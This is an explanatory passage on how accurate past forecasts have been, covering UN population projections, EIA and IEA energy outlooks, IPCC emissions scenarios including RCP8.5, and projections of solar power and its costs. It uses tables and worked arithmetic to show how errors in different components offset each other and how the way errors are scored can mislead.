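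Errors in the components can also offset each other, as they did in the UN's 1958 projection. Keilman compared its birth and death rates with later estimates. The table gives the errors per 1,000 people a year for four of his eight periods. The last column is the difference between the two errors.

| Period | Error in birth rate | Error in death rate | Resulting error in growth |
|---|---|---|---|
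| 1955–60 | +3.4 | +7.7 | −4.3 |
| 1965–70 | +3.2 | +7.6 | −4.4 |
| 1975–80 | +8.7 | +6.0 | +2.7 |
| 1985–90 | +10.1 | +7.7 | +2.4 |

The UN projected too many births and too many deaths in every period. It overestimated deaths more than births until the mid-1970s and did the reverse afterwards, which helps explain why its 1980 population was too low and its growth after that too fast. For the late 1980s, it projected about 10 too many births per 1,000 people each year, but also nearly 8 too many deaths, which cancelled most of the error in the total. The projection would have been far less accurate for planning maternity wards or pensions than its 3.6% error for 2000 suggests.

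### Errors in the starting count

The National Research Council panel found that even the starting populations in projections differed from later estimates by about 3% on average, because forecasters worked from old censuses or incomplete records. In most sets of projections, the starting population was off by at least 20% for five to eight countries.

These base-data errors matter most at short horizons. They accounted for at least 60% of the variation in bias between countries at five years, about 40% at ten, 20% at twenty and 10% at thirty. A starting count that is 3% too high stays roughly 3% too high, while errors in the assumed rates build up with every step of the projection.

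The 10% figure probably understates the error that poor data cause over thirty years, because it covers only the number of people. Forecasters also have to estimate current birth and death rates, and a wrong estimate usually leads to a wrong projected trend. According to the panel, errors in these starting estimates accounted for half of the explained variation in the errors of projected fertility and life expectancy.

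Census results have led to some very large corrections. The seventeen revisions of the estimated 1950 world population include an increase after China's 1953 census, when the UN added 100 million people to its figure for China. Nigeria's 1991 census counted 35 million fewer people than demographers had expected. Errors in rich countries have been smaller. For example, Italy's census around 1990 counted almost a million fewer residents than its records of births and deaths had implied.

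Keilman separated base-data errors from wrong assumptions by following each cohort through the projection. The UN's early projection for Central America had 5% too many people aged 35–39 in 1950. The same 5% excess appeared among people aged 40–44 in 1955 and 45–49 in 1960. He subtracted each cohort's starting error from its later errors and attributed the rest to wrong assumptions.

This correction removed nearly all of the average error in the age structure in Africa and more than halved the errors for people over 40 in Asia. It made little difference in Europe and Northern America, where the starting counts were good and the errors came from the assumptions. The method resembles the conditional score for climate models and has a similar weakness, because errors in the starting counts and errors in the assumptions are not fully independent. When China's census revealed 100 million extra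 people, the UN also concluded that it had been assuming too many deaths.

Correcting the starting population count made the projection look worse in about a third of cases, because the error in the count had been hiding an error in the rates.

Revised data can reverse the direction of an error. A 1979 study reported that the UN had overestimated China's population growth in the 1960s and 1970s, but Keilman later found that the UN had underestimated it. Between the two studies, the estimate of China's 1975 population had risen from 839 million to 895 million. Keilman scored the forecasts against the latest data because they are probably closest to the truth, while acknowledging that the forecasters could not have known them.

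### Fertility, mortality and migration

Wrong assumptions about fertility matter more as the horizon lengthens. On their own, they accounted for 4% of the variation in country errors at five years and 27% at thirty. The error compounds because a projection with too many or too few births will later have the wrong number of parents.

Projections of the *total fertility rate*, the average number of children per woman at current birth rates, were too high by an average of 0.1 children after five years and 0.3 after twenty. The average error regardless of direction was 0.4 children after five years and 0.8 after twenty. The longer projections were too low only in sub-Saharan Africa.

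Keilman found that the UN's projections from the early 1980s slightly underestimated world birth rates, whereas earlier ones had overestimated them. Birth rates in both China and India turned out higher than the UN had assumed in the early 1980s.

The panel reports that fertility errors counted three to four times as much as mortality errors when compared by variance. On average, projected birth rates missed by 3.4 per 1,000 people a year and projected death rates by 1.9, so the birth-rate errors were about 1.8 times as large. Variance squares the errors, which raises that ratio to about 3.2.

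Life expectancy rose faster than forecasters expected in most regions, and their projections missed it by an average of 4 years at a twenty-year horizon. In sub-Saharan Africa they overestimated it by almost 5 years, partly because of HIV/AIDS. They also repeatedly expected it to rise in the Soviet Union and its successor states, where it stayed between 67.5 and 69.5 years from 1970 onwards.

#### The very young and the very old

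These mistakes are clearer in the age structure than in the total. In 15-year projections for Europe and Northern America, the UN projected 12% too many children under 5 and 12% too few people aged 80 and over. The first error came mainly from an unforeseen fall in birth rates, and the second from improvements in survival, especially among women. Projections for most ages between 15 and 64 were within 2% in the major world regions, because nearly all of those people had already been born.

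The same pattern appeared in most regions but not in every country. China's projections had too few children and too many old people. The projections for India and the United States had too few of both, and Brazil's had too many of both. A correction based on the European pattern would have made China's projections worse.

#### Migration

The panel found that projections got the direction of net migration right only about 60% of the time. Even then, the projected rate was usually off by at least a factor of two. For most countries these errors hardly mattered, because few people moved relative to the size of the population.

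A small number of countries account for much of the error in population projections. The panel called a change of at least 2.5 percentage points in annual population growth between one five-year period and the next a "demographic quake", and found such changes in about two dozen countries between 1970 and 2000. Its examples include wars in Lebanon and Liberia and the invasion of Kuwait. Projected migration rates were off by 13.5 per 1,000 people in countries that had experienced quakes and by 2.6 per 1,000 elsewhere. Errors in total population were two to three times as large in the countries with quakes.

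Over horizons of ten to thirty years, migration errors accounted for 25–32% of the variation in country errors, about as much as fertility errors at the longest horizon. Unlike fertility errors, migration errors did not grow with the horizon. Forecasters could not foresee a war five years ahead any better than one twenty years ahead. Better data on births and deaths would do little to reduce migration errors.

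### National forecasts

National statistical offices in industrialised countries have made large errors, even though each office projects only one country, unlike the UN, and knows it well. Keilman summarises evaluations of official forecasts made in these countries since the 1960s. After fifteen years, some forecasts were up to 30% too high for children under 5, and some were at least 15% too low for women aged 85 and over. He concludes that the older forecasts were useful for perhaps ten to fifteen years and certainly no longer. More sophisticated methods were only weakly associated with better accuracy.

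Even with good data, forecasters missed turning points in fertility. In the United Kingdom, official forecasters missed the baby boom and then the later falls in fertility, according to Chris Shaw's 2007 review of fifty years of British projections. A forecaster who treats a rise in birth rates as temporary will miss a boom, while one who treats it as permanent will miss the boom's end.

Errors are also larger for parts of a country than for the whole. Data For India's *Population projections and their track record* compares India's official projections with census counts five or six years later. At the last three censuses, the official national projections were off by 1–2%, and the UN's were off by 1 percentage point or less. But the official projections made in 2006 were 6.5% too low for Tamil Nadu's 2011 population and 6.1% too low for Bihar's. Officials have substantially overestimated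 Kerala's population in every round since the 1980s.

Projections can also start from outdated data. By November 2024, India had still not held its 2021 census, so forecasters had to work from a count that was thirteen years old. The good record at five or six years is little guide to the accuracy of projections that start from such an old count.

### UN projections since 2000

The UN's record on world population still looks good when scorers include later years. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) compares UN editions since 1968 with the estimates published in 2022. Most projections for years up to 2020 were within 1–2%, and none missed by more than 5%. But the comparison mixes short and long horizons, and the newer editions have had an easier test, since none published since 2000 has yet run for thirty years.

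[Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*, a newsletter about the UN, reports that the UN's 1984 projection of when the world would reach 8 billion people was right to within a few months, almost four decades ahead. This is the best result the newsletter could pick from 28 editions of the UN's projections, though, and the projected path to 8 billion was less accurate than the date. Keilman's figures show that the 1984 projection had too few births and too many deaths in the late 1980s, so it underestimated growth by about 1.5 per 1,000 people a year. Later errors in the opposite direction must have offset most of this shortfall.

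Projections for the end of this century have changed much more than those for the near future. In 2019, the UN expected the population to reach 10.9 billion in 2100 and to keep growing. In 2022, it expected a peak of about 10.4 billion in the 2080s. Its 2024 projections lowered the peak slightly, to 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. They drew on 1,910 censuses, 79 more than the 2022 projections, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates* reports that the UN now gives an 80% chance that the population will peak this century, up from 30% a decade earlier.

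Early data suggest that the 2024 edition of the UN's projections still assumes too many births in some countries. *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, reports that the UN expected 6.2 births per 1,000 people in China in 2025, but China recorded 5.6. The projection was about 11% too high after one year. In Turkey, the UN projects about 1,046,000 births in 2026, but the country recorded only 895,374 in 2025, according to *Doğum oranında Hindistan Çin'e fark attı* in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. Births would have to rise by 17% in one year to match the projection.

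Alongside the fall in fertility, Wood Mackenzie also notes that China's population is 9.6 million below the UN's projection. Lower fertility can explain only a small part of this gap. A shortfall of 0.6 births per 1,000 people in a country of 1.4 billion is about 840,000 births a year, or 1.7 million over two years. Most of the remaining 8 million or so probably reflects different starting counts or dates, consistent with the panel's finding that base-data errors dominate at short horizons.

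The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick project that the world's population will peak at 9 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese outlet 红星新闻 in *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). They find that fertility is still trending downward in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of long-term stabilisation in any. Their peak is much earlier than the UN expects, but close to that of the UN's low-fertility variant, which Wood Mackenzie puts at 8.9 billion in 2053.

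These views also differ on a nearer date, the year when world fertility falls below the replacement level, at which each generation just replaces itself. The two economists think this may happen in 2026, while [Re]Group gives 2036. It will be hard to tell which date is right, because replacement for the world as a whole is slightly above 2.1 children per woman and current estimates of fertility are about 2.2. A small revision to the data could move the estimated date by years.

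Wood Mackenzie had expected a new UN edition in July 2026, but [Re]Group reports that budget cuts have pushed it into 2027. Even then, the world total will be a poor test of the fertility assumptions. The UN projects about 132.5 million births in 2026. If it overestimated births by 10% every year for five years, its world total would be too high by about 66 million people, or 0.8%. The UN and US Census Bureau estimates of the 2023 world population already differ by that much. A scorer should look first at the number of children under 5, which would be about 10% too high.

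## Energy demand and emissions outlooks

The last official US forecast before the 1973 oil embargo was that the country would use 201 exajoules (EJ) of energy in 2000, nearly twice the 103 EJ it actually used. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) compared this forecast with other long-range forecasts in *What Can History Teach Us?* and concluded that energy use in 2000 was lower than almost every forecaster had thought plausible.

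| Forecast for 2000 | Energy use (EJ) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, 1963, medium projection | 141 | +37% |
| Last official forecast before the 1973 embargo | 201 | +95% |
| Revision by one of its authors, 1975 | 172 | +67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | 168 | +63% |

For decades before the embargo, American energy use had risen in step with gross domestic product (GDP). The official forecast assumed this would continue and projected that energy use would grow by 3.6% a year, about as fast as in the previous two decades. Then the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 pushed households and firms to use energy more efficiently, and the economy also grew more slowly. The 1975 revision allowed for higher prices and new policies, but not nearly enough.

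The 1979 forecast is the most revealing because its price assumptions were close to the actual prices in 2000, so correcting them would not have fixed it. Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson assumed crude oil at roughly $25 a barrel and electricity at about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, in 2000 dollars. Craig and colleagues cite a later analysis by researchers who found that models of this type give the right consumption for 2000 only with energy prices several times higher than the real ones, and who blamed the way the models handled technological change.

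Some forecasters also extended trends that had an obvious limit. The engineer Chauncey Starr projected that electricity's share of American energy use would keep growing by 2.6% a year, which implied a share of about 50% in 2000, but the actual share that year was 33%. California's energy planners did better in the 1970s by asking what people used electricity for. Nearly every household in the Sacramento valley already had air conditioning, so the planners correctly expected growth in demand to slow.

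### Right totals for the wrong reasons

The 1963 projection was almost exactly right for 1980 because two errors cancelled. In the 1960s, energy use grew faster than projected, and after the embargo it grew much more slowly than projected. By 2000, the projection was 37% too high.

The physicist Amory Lovins came closest to the country's actual energy use in 2000. His "soft path" scenario, published in the 1970s to show that the country could manage with much less energy, got the total almost exactly right. However, it had energy use falling at the end of the century, when it was actually rising by 1.7% a year, and renewables supplying 26% of energy instead of 7%. Lovins was describing a path he wanted the country to take, so the match is weak evidence of forecasting skill. It is better evidence that low energy use was possible, which most forecasters had missed.

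Expert opinion at the time was little help in identifying the accurate study. In a survey of nearly 200 energy specialists, those who favoured growth and nuclear power gave the quality of Lovins's work an E, the lowest grade, while those more concerned about the environment gave it an A−.

### Output and energy intensity

A country's energy use equals its economic output multiplied by its *energy intensity*, the energy used per unit of output:

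energy use = GDP × (energy use ÷ GDP)

A simple outlook projects the two factors separately and multiplies them. Larger models add up demand from homes, factories and vehicles, but a scorer can still split their totals into the same two factors.

Suppose a forecaster expects GDP to grow by 50% over fifteen years and energy intensity to fall by 30%, which implies a 5% rise in energy use (1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05). If GDP actually grows by 30% and intensity falls by 20%, energy use rises by 4% (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04). Projected energy use is then only 1% too high, although projected GDP is 15% too high and projected intensity is 12.5% too low.

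If the forecaster had got GDP right and changed nothing else, the projection would have been 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, which is 12.5% too low. That is much less accurate than the original projection, in which the two errors offset each other.

In *The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption*, O'Neill and Desai (2003) compared projections from the US Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *Annual Energy Outlook*, starting with the 1982 edition, with outcomes up to the early 2000s. The mean absolute error for energy consumption was about 2% at horizons of up to nine years and about 4% at ten to thirteen years. At horizons of ten years or more, projected GDP was too high and projected energy intensity too low, both by more than 15%, and these errors offset each other in the consumption projections.

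They also separated errors in the projected trend from errors in the starting figures and ordinary year-to-year swings in consumption. The swings alone produced an error of about 1%, which a model designed to project trends cannot avoid. The trend errors in GDP and intensity were large, and neither shrank over the period, even though the EIA had introduced a more detailed model in 1994. The agency took its GDP forecasts largely from an outside firm, so the GDP errors came mostly from the model's inputs. But economic growth is a main driver of energy use in the model, so a projection that assumed too much growth should have overestimated energy use. It didn't, which points to a separate mistake in the model's handling of intensity or in its energy prices.

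### How the Annual Energy Outlook scored later

O'Neill and Desai found that the EIA tended to project too little energy consumption, but the EIA's later *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) found the opposite. It compares the main projection, the Reference case, in every Outlook since 1994 with outcomes up to 2021, and 81% of the projections for total energy consumption were too high.

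| Quantity | Mean absolute error | Share of projections that were too high |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy consumption | 9.2% | 81% |
| Electricity sales | 7.4% | 71% |
| Natural gas production | 11.3% | 39% |
| Crude oil production | 19.4% | 32% |
| Coal consumption | 36.0% | 80% |
| Energy-related carbon dioxide emissions | 14.6% | 80% |
| Energy intensity | 11.7% | 96% |
| Price of imported crude oil, after inflation | 45.6% | 33% |

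The error changed direction partly because scorers had more years to check. The 1996 edition's projection of energy consumption was 3.8% too low for 2000 and 10.4% too high for 2015. A user who had noticed the early shortfalls and raised the later figures would have made them less accurate.

These averages combine projections for the current year with others more than twenty years ahead, so they don't show the typical error at any particular horizon. For total energy consumption, the standard deviation of the errors grows from 2% one year after a projection's first year to 8% after ten years. For coal consumption, it grows from 5% to 41%. Total consumption changes slowly because people take a long time to replace cars, appliances and factory equipment, but power companies can switch fuels much faster.

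Percentage errors can also mislead. The mean absolute error for net petroleum imports is 488%, largely because imports fell close to zero and then turned negative when the United States became a net exporter in late 2019. Dividing by a number near zero makes even a moderate error look very large. The text of the 2022 review also states that projections of gas-fired electricity were about 19.8% higher than the outcomes, but 19.8% is the average size of the error, and the tables show that only 8% of those projections were too high.

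#### Two editions with the same error

The 1998 and 2007 editions had almost the same error for 2019, the last year before the pandemic. They projected 17% and 16% too much energy consumption. The EIA tables contain enough detail to split each error into its parts, which multiply to give the total:

| Edition | Starting energy figure | GDP growth | Change in intensity | Energy consumption in 2019 |
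|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 0% | −9% | +29% | +17% |
| 2007 | +1% | +17% | −2% | +16% |

The 1998 edition expected too little economic growth and far too little improvement in energy intensity. The 2007 edition got the improvement in intensity about right but expected the economy to grow by 2.9% a year. It grew by 1.8%, partly because of the financial crisis. Improving the projections would therefore require better forecasts of energy efficiency in the 1998 edition and of economic growth in the 2007 edition. O'Neill and Desai found that projections of GDP were too high and projections of intensity much too low, so the errors offset each other. Neither edition shows that pattern, so forecasters should not rely on those errors to keep cancelling.

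The 1998 and 2007 editions both did worse than a naive benchmark of no change. American energy consumption in 2019 was less than 1% above its 2006 level, so the benchmark's error was small and the 2007 edition has a skill score of about −19. The 1998 edition scores about −2 against a benchmark of no change from 1997.

### Shale gas, oil and coal

In a review released in March 2026, the EIA says it projected too much energy consumption because of later efficiency rules, the slow economy after 2008, the pandemic and a long-term shift towards activities that need less energy. The largest errors for individual fuels came from a change in drilling.

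From about 2008, American companies drilled longer horizontal wells and improved hydraulic fracturing, which uses high-pressure fluid to release gas and oil from dense rock. Gas production grew faster than in nearly all of the agency's cases, and in some years it exceeded even the case with unusually plentiful resources and rapid technical progress. Crude oil production followed in the early 2010s. The repeal of restrictions on crude exports in late 2015 then allowed exports to rise faster than earlier editions had projected.

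Cheap gas also made the coal projections wrong, because it led power companies to burn more gas and less coal. The 2007 edition projected that Americans would use 1,350 million short tons of coal in 2019. They used 587 million, so the projection was 130% too high. In the 2020s, environmental rules contributed to further closures of coal plants.

The errors in gas production, gas prices, coal use and oil imports reflect much of the same surprise, so counting them as four independent failures would overstate the evidence against the model. The errors still mattered to different people, since a coal company and a gas importer would have lost money for different reasons.

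The 2007 edition projected that energy-related carbon dioxide emissions would rise by 15% between 2006 and 2019, but they fell by 13%. Its figure for 2019 was 33% too high. About half of that error came from overestimating energy consumption, and the other half from overestimating the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of energy.

### Projections that assume unchanged law

EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Forecast Evaluation 2005* (2005) explains that the Reference case assumes unchanged law to provide a policy-neutral baseline for analysing new proposals. To estimate how much fuel a new efficiency standard would save, for example, the agency can run its model with and without the standard and compare the results. If the baseline already included standards that Congress seemed likely to pass, the estimated saving would be too small. The agency also has a statutory duty to be policy-neutral.

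Excluding new laws from a projection biases it when those laws tend to push energy use in one direction. New American laws and regulations have generally reduced energy intensity, so a projection that leaves them out will usually overestimate energy use.

Assuming that laws will stay the same can also make projections too low. A 1978 law restricted the use of natural gas in power plants and industrial boilers. Congress repealed it in 1987, and gas use rose sharply. EIA (2005) notes that editions of the outlook completed before the repeal or just after it underestimated gas consumption in 2000 by much more than later editions did.

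The unchanged-law rule probably explains less of the overall record than the 96% figure for energy intensity suggests. In its first year, the 1998 edition's intensity was already 8% too high, and the 2007 edition's was 6% too high. Their energy figures for those years were almost exactly right, so the excess came from GDP figures that have since been revised upward, not from future legislation. After correcting for this, the 2007 edition's intensity was slightly too low in 2019. Unforeseen efficiency laws therefore can't explain much of its overshoot in energy consumption, unless some other error offset their effect on intensity.

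If such a projection is meant to estimate what would happen under current law, it is not wrong just because Congress passed a new law. A fair test would rerun the old model with the laws Congress actually passed, much as climate researchers correct for forcing, and count only the remaining error against the model. Using current law does not excuse a model for missing shale gas or assuming too much economic growth.

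The same projection is probably wrong as a forecast, because twenty years without a new energy law would be very unusual. Anyone who uses the Reference case to decide whether to build a power plant needs to add a judgment about what Congress is likely to do, because the EIA deliberately leaves that out.

### The International Energy Agency's outlooks

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes global projections in its *World Energy Outlook*. Since 2010, its central scenario has generally included policies that governments had announced but not yet fully carried out. This makes it closer to a forecast than the EIA's Reference case, although the IEA does not present the scenario as a forecast.

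A 2025 evaluation of the editions published from 1993 to 2022 found their totals largely accurate for both primary energy (energy as extracted or captured) and final energy (energy as delivered to users). This is a better record than the EIA's for the United States since the mid-1990s, but the comparison is not quite fair because national errors can cancel out in a world total, as they did in the UN's population totals.

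Earlier IEA forecasts also had offsetting errors. In a 2002 study cited by O'Neill and Desai, Hans Linderoth examined the agency's forecasts for rich countries between 1978 and 1994. He found that small errors in total consumption typically resulted from large errors in opposite directions for transport and industry. An accurate total helps estimate how much energy the world will need, but an oil company or a carmaker also needs accurate forecasts for individual sectors.

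### The IPCC's emissions scenarios

Climate researchers need emissions figures for the whole century, much further ahead than most energy outlooks run. The IPCC's reports have drawn on four successive sets of scenarios, published from 1990 onwards. They extend the split used above by adding population and the carbon dioxide released per unit of energy:

emissions = population × GDP per person × energy intensity × carbon dioxide per unit of energy

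Most of the scenarios come without probabilities, so a scorer can't say that the set as a whole missed by a certain percentage, but can still check which scenarios actual emissions have followed. *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions for IPCC reports* (2021), by Jiesper Pedersen and colleagues, compares all four sets with carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry between 1990 and 2018. Actual emissions were consistent with the medium scenarios in each set.

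As with population, the global match hides regional differences. Emissions in rich countries stayed close to scenarios that assumed a turn towards sustainability, while emissions in the rest of the world were closer to scenarios of rapid growth or regional competition. A middle scenario could therefore match the global total without describing either group of countries well.

A few years of fast emissions growth in the early 2000s were a poor guide to which scenario the world would follow. In 2007 Michael Raupach and colleagues reported that emissions had been growing faster since 2000 than in the most fossil-intensive of the IPCC's scenarios from the late 1990s. Many people concluded at the time that the scenarios were too optimistic. China's industrial boom was driving much of that growth, and global emissions grew much more slowly in the 2010s.

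Matthew Burgess and colleagues, including Roger Pielke Jr., judged the newer scenarios less favourably. They found that emissions grew more slowly between 2005 and 2017 than projected in the baseline scenarios, which assume no new climate policy. This was mainly because GDP per person grew more slowly than the scenarios assumed, as in the EIA's 2007 edition. Their finding does not directly contradict Pedersen and colleagues, whose comparison covers a longer period and includes older scenarios.

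#### The dispute over RCP8.5

The most contested scenario is RCP8.5, published in 2011. RCP stands for "representative concentration pathway", and 8.5 is the radiative forcing in 2100, in W/m². It was the highest of four pathways and was near the top of the range of published scenarios without climate policy. Many studies of climate damage nevertheless used it as "business as usual", the path the world would follow if governments did nothing more.

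In a 2020 article in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that it was misleading to label RCP8.5 "business as usual". The scenario requires coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century, which looked increasingly unlikely as clean energy became cheaper and governments adopted climate policies. Studies that presented it as the expected outcome therefore exaggerated the likely damage.

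Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the scenario the same year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They calculated that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of those in the scenario, and argued that the scenario remained useful for planning up to mid-century. Cumulative emissions are a sensible quantity to compare because warming depends largely on them. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match relied on emissions from land use, which are much more uncertain than those from fossil fuels, and that fossil emissions were heading well below the scenario.

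Hausfather and Peters have the stronger case about the rest of the century. The pathways had not yet moved far apart by 2020, so fifteen years of data can hardly test a scenario whose most unusual feature is a huge expansion of coal in later decades. In 2021 the IPCC described the likelihood of such high-emission scenarios as low. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the scenarios for the next round of climate models, have since judged emissions at that level implausible.

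RCP8.5 is still useful as a stress test. Warming could be greater than expected even with lower emissions, for example if thawing soils release more carbon than models assume, and an engineer designing a sea wall may want to know what happens in an extreme case. Like Hansen's highest scenario, RCP8.5 isn't a failed forecast just because emissions stay below it. But calling it "business as usual" turned it into a forecast, and as a forecast for the whole century it now looks much too high.

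## Forecasts of solar, wind and nuclear power and their costs

The International Energy Agency (IEA) has projected the world's total energy use fairly accurately, but its solar projections have been far too low. In the central scenario of its 2015 *World Energy Outlook*, the IEA projected 1,405 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity worldwide in 2050. Actual capacity had already reached 1,610 GW by 2023, according to *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (Evans and Viisainen, 2024). Solar supplied too little of the world's energy for this error to noticeably affect the accuracy of the IEA's projections of total energy use.

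Official forecasters in the 1970s made the opposite mistake about nuclear power. They expected a young technology to keep growing quickly, but its growth slowed and reactors became more expensive. Anyone proposing a rule that would have improved the solar projections should therefore also test it on the nuclear ones.

### Flat projections of a growing market

Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, compared the solar capacity that 13 editions of the IEA's outlook projected would be added each year with the capacity actually added. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017) quotes his conclusion that since 2002 the agency had always assumed the sector "would hardly grow or even contract". Each projection started from the latest level of annual additions and stayed roughly flat. When actual additions rose, the next edition's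 projection started higher but was again roughly flat.

| Edition | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2010 | 1–5 GW added in 2015 | 50 GW |
| 2010 | about 85 GW installed by 2017 | about 400 GW |
| 2015 | 1,405 GW installed by 2050 | 1,610 GW by 2023 |
| 2018 | additions falling to 90 GW a year by 2035 | 593 GW added in 2024 |

The first row comes from *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), by Greenpeace's Unearthed, and the second from DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018). The 2018 projection comes from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The 2024 additions come from a later pv magazine article in which Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland discuss their study of the 1993–2022 editions. Greenpeace and the LUT researchers advocate renewable energy, but these errors are much too large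 to depend on the choice of source.

The 2015 edition also projected roughly flat annual additions for renewables as a whole. The IEA projected 144 GW a year through 2040, up from the 130 GW added in 2014, according to RenewEconomy's *IEA talks Energy Transition, but still low-balls future growth* (2015). The world added 560 GW in 2023.

The solar figures were conservative even in the agency's net-zero scenario, which works backwards from a climate target. In the 2022 version, additions peaked at 657 GW a year in 2040, only 11% more than the world added in 2024.

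Wind projections also levelled off too early. *World Energy Outlook hides the real potential of renewables*, an article reposted by the battery-equipment company Neware, reports that the IEA had to raise its wind and solar projections every year from 2006, but each edition still showed growth levelling off by 2020. The errors were probably smaller for wind, because its capacity grew about sixfold after 2010 while solar capacity grew about fortyfold. The agency also left offshore wind out of its outlooks until offshore wind farms were already supplying a significant amount of electricity, according to the University of Technology Sydney's *IEA World Energy Outlook: A critical review 2000-2020*, which summarises a review by Sven Teske.

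The IEA has since raised its long-range solar projection to more than 16,000 GW of capacity by 2050 in the 2024 edition, about eleven times the 2015 figure. But its near-term projection is flat again. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* reports that additions in the 2025 edition average 540–650 GW a year across two scenarios, close to the 2024 level. Lopez and his colleagues expect the market to reach 1,000 GW a year between 2025 and 2030, so scorers will soon be able to compare the two forecasts. The IEA could be right this time, since the solar market can't keep growing forever.

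### Why percentage errors mislead here

The IEA projected flat annual additions, which is the same as a naive "no change" forecast, so its projections had a skill score of about zero against that benchmark. An ordinary percentage error can hide this lack of skill. A growth benchmark would have been harder to beat.

The world added 98.9 GW of solar in 2017, about twice as much as in 2015. Suppose one forecaster expected additions to stay at that level and another expected them to keep doubling every two years. For 2024, the first would have projected 99 GW and the second about 1,120 GW. Additions were actually 593 GW, so the flat projection was 83% too low and the growth projection 89% too high. The flat projection had a slightly smaller percentage error, but it was too low by a factor of 6, while the growth projection was too high by a factor of only 1.9.

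Percentage errors are misleading because a projection can be any amount too high but never more than 100% too low. Scoring by them therefore favours low projections of anything that grows several times over. Researchers who test technology forecasts often measure errors on a logarithmic scale, so a projection six times too low counts as much as one six times too high.

Growth benchmarks can also fail badly. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) extrapolated the exponential growth of solar energy and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. Electricity from all sources met only 20% of final energy demand in 2023, so solar would have to replace nearly every other source of electricity within four years. Farmer and Lafond offered the figure as a rough comparison and warned that production is more likely than cost to depart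 from an exponential trend.

### Why the projections stayed flat

Jonathan Koomey, a co-author of the 2002 review of American energy forecasts, argues in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that the IEA treated government policy as the main, and perhaps only, driver of solar. In its 2017 projections, renewing policies when they expired nearly doubled annual installations in 2040, and adopting stronger policies doubled them again. Without new policies, installations hardly grew. Koomey finds this inconsistent, because if existing policies had caused a decade of rapid growth, keeping them in place should have allowed some of that growth to continue.

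The IEA also assumed that solar would stay expensive. The Energy Watch Group, a German-led network that promotes renewable energy, found that the investment costs the 2015 edition assumed for 2025–2040 had already been reached in 2015, according to pv magazine's *IEA renewables forecast inadequately low, includes serious errors, says NGO* (2015). A model whose costs are ten or more years behind the market will project too little solar even if everything else in it is right.

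Koomey suspects another cause, a limit built into the IEA's model on the amount of variable power on the grid. Modellers add such limits because grids need backup when the sun sets or the wind drops. He had found three layers of them in the US Energy Information Administration's model, where they held back wind power even in scenarios with high carbon taxes. He does not show that the IEA's model had the same problem, and a limit on solar's share should not have mattered while that share was still tiny.

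Some critics blame politics. Teske told DW that he had heard unofficially that the amount of nuclear power in the scenarios was "basically dictated". His review found that the outlooks projected too much fossil fuel, nuclear power and carbon capture, and too few renewables. Pressure from member governments might produce this pattern, but modellers who expected established industries to stay dominant would have made the same errors. Experts with no connection to the agency also underestimated how quickly clean energy costs would fall.

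### The agency's defence

An IEA spokesman told DW that critics misunderstood the outlook, whose scenarios are based on government policies and are not forecasts. According to the 2024 edition, too, none of its scenarios should be viewed as a forecast. This is a fair defence against errors that came from new policies, as is the American rule of assuming unchanged law. The 2015 edition, for example, came out before the Paris climate agreement.

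This defence is weaker against the other errors. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2024* says the stated-policies scenario is based on the latest market data and technology costs as well as policies. If the solar costs were out of date, the projection was wrong by the scenario's own definition. Unearthed also argues that governments did not become ten times more ambitious about solar between 2005 and 2010, although the technology could deliver far more by the end of that period. Scoring the projection conditional on the policies that governments actually adopted would show how much of the error came from policy.

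The IEA also publishes a five-year renewables outlook that it does call a forecast, so readers can score it without arguing over whether the agency meant it as a prediction.

### Learning curves

The main alternative to assuming fixed costs is a *learning curve*, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 for aircraft production:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

Cumulative production is the total amount made so far, *a* sets the overall level of cost, and *b* sets how quickly the cost falls. Doubling cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whatever the starting point.

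Suppose solar panels cost $1.00 per watt once manufacturers have made 100 GW of them, and *b* is 0.32. Since 2^(−0.32) is about 0.80, the cost falls by about 20% with each doubling, to $0.80 at 200 GW, $0.64 at 400 GW and $0.51 at 800 GW. Each doubling requires twice as much new production as the last, so the cost falls more slowly over time unless the market keeps growing.

Koomey puts the historical fall in solar costs at 20–25% per doubling of total capacity. This makes the IEA's projections of flat annual additions look odd even on their own assumptions, because they imply that costs would roughly halve while annual additions stayed the same. The world had about 400 GW of solar at the end of 2017. Adding 100 GW a year for twenty years would have raised the total to 2,400 GW, or about 2.6 doublings, and cut costs by 44–52%.

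Forecasting costs with a learning curve requires a forecast of production. Moore's law, generalized to technologies other than computer chips, avoids this step by assuming that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. The two rules give the same forecast when cumulative production also grows by a fixed percentage each year. If it grows by 40% a year and the learning curve's exponent *b* is 0.32, costs fall by about 10% a year (1.4^(−0.32) ≈ 0.90), which is roughly how fast solar module costs have fallen since 1980.

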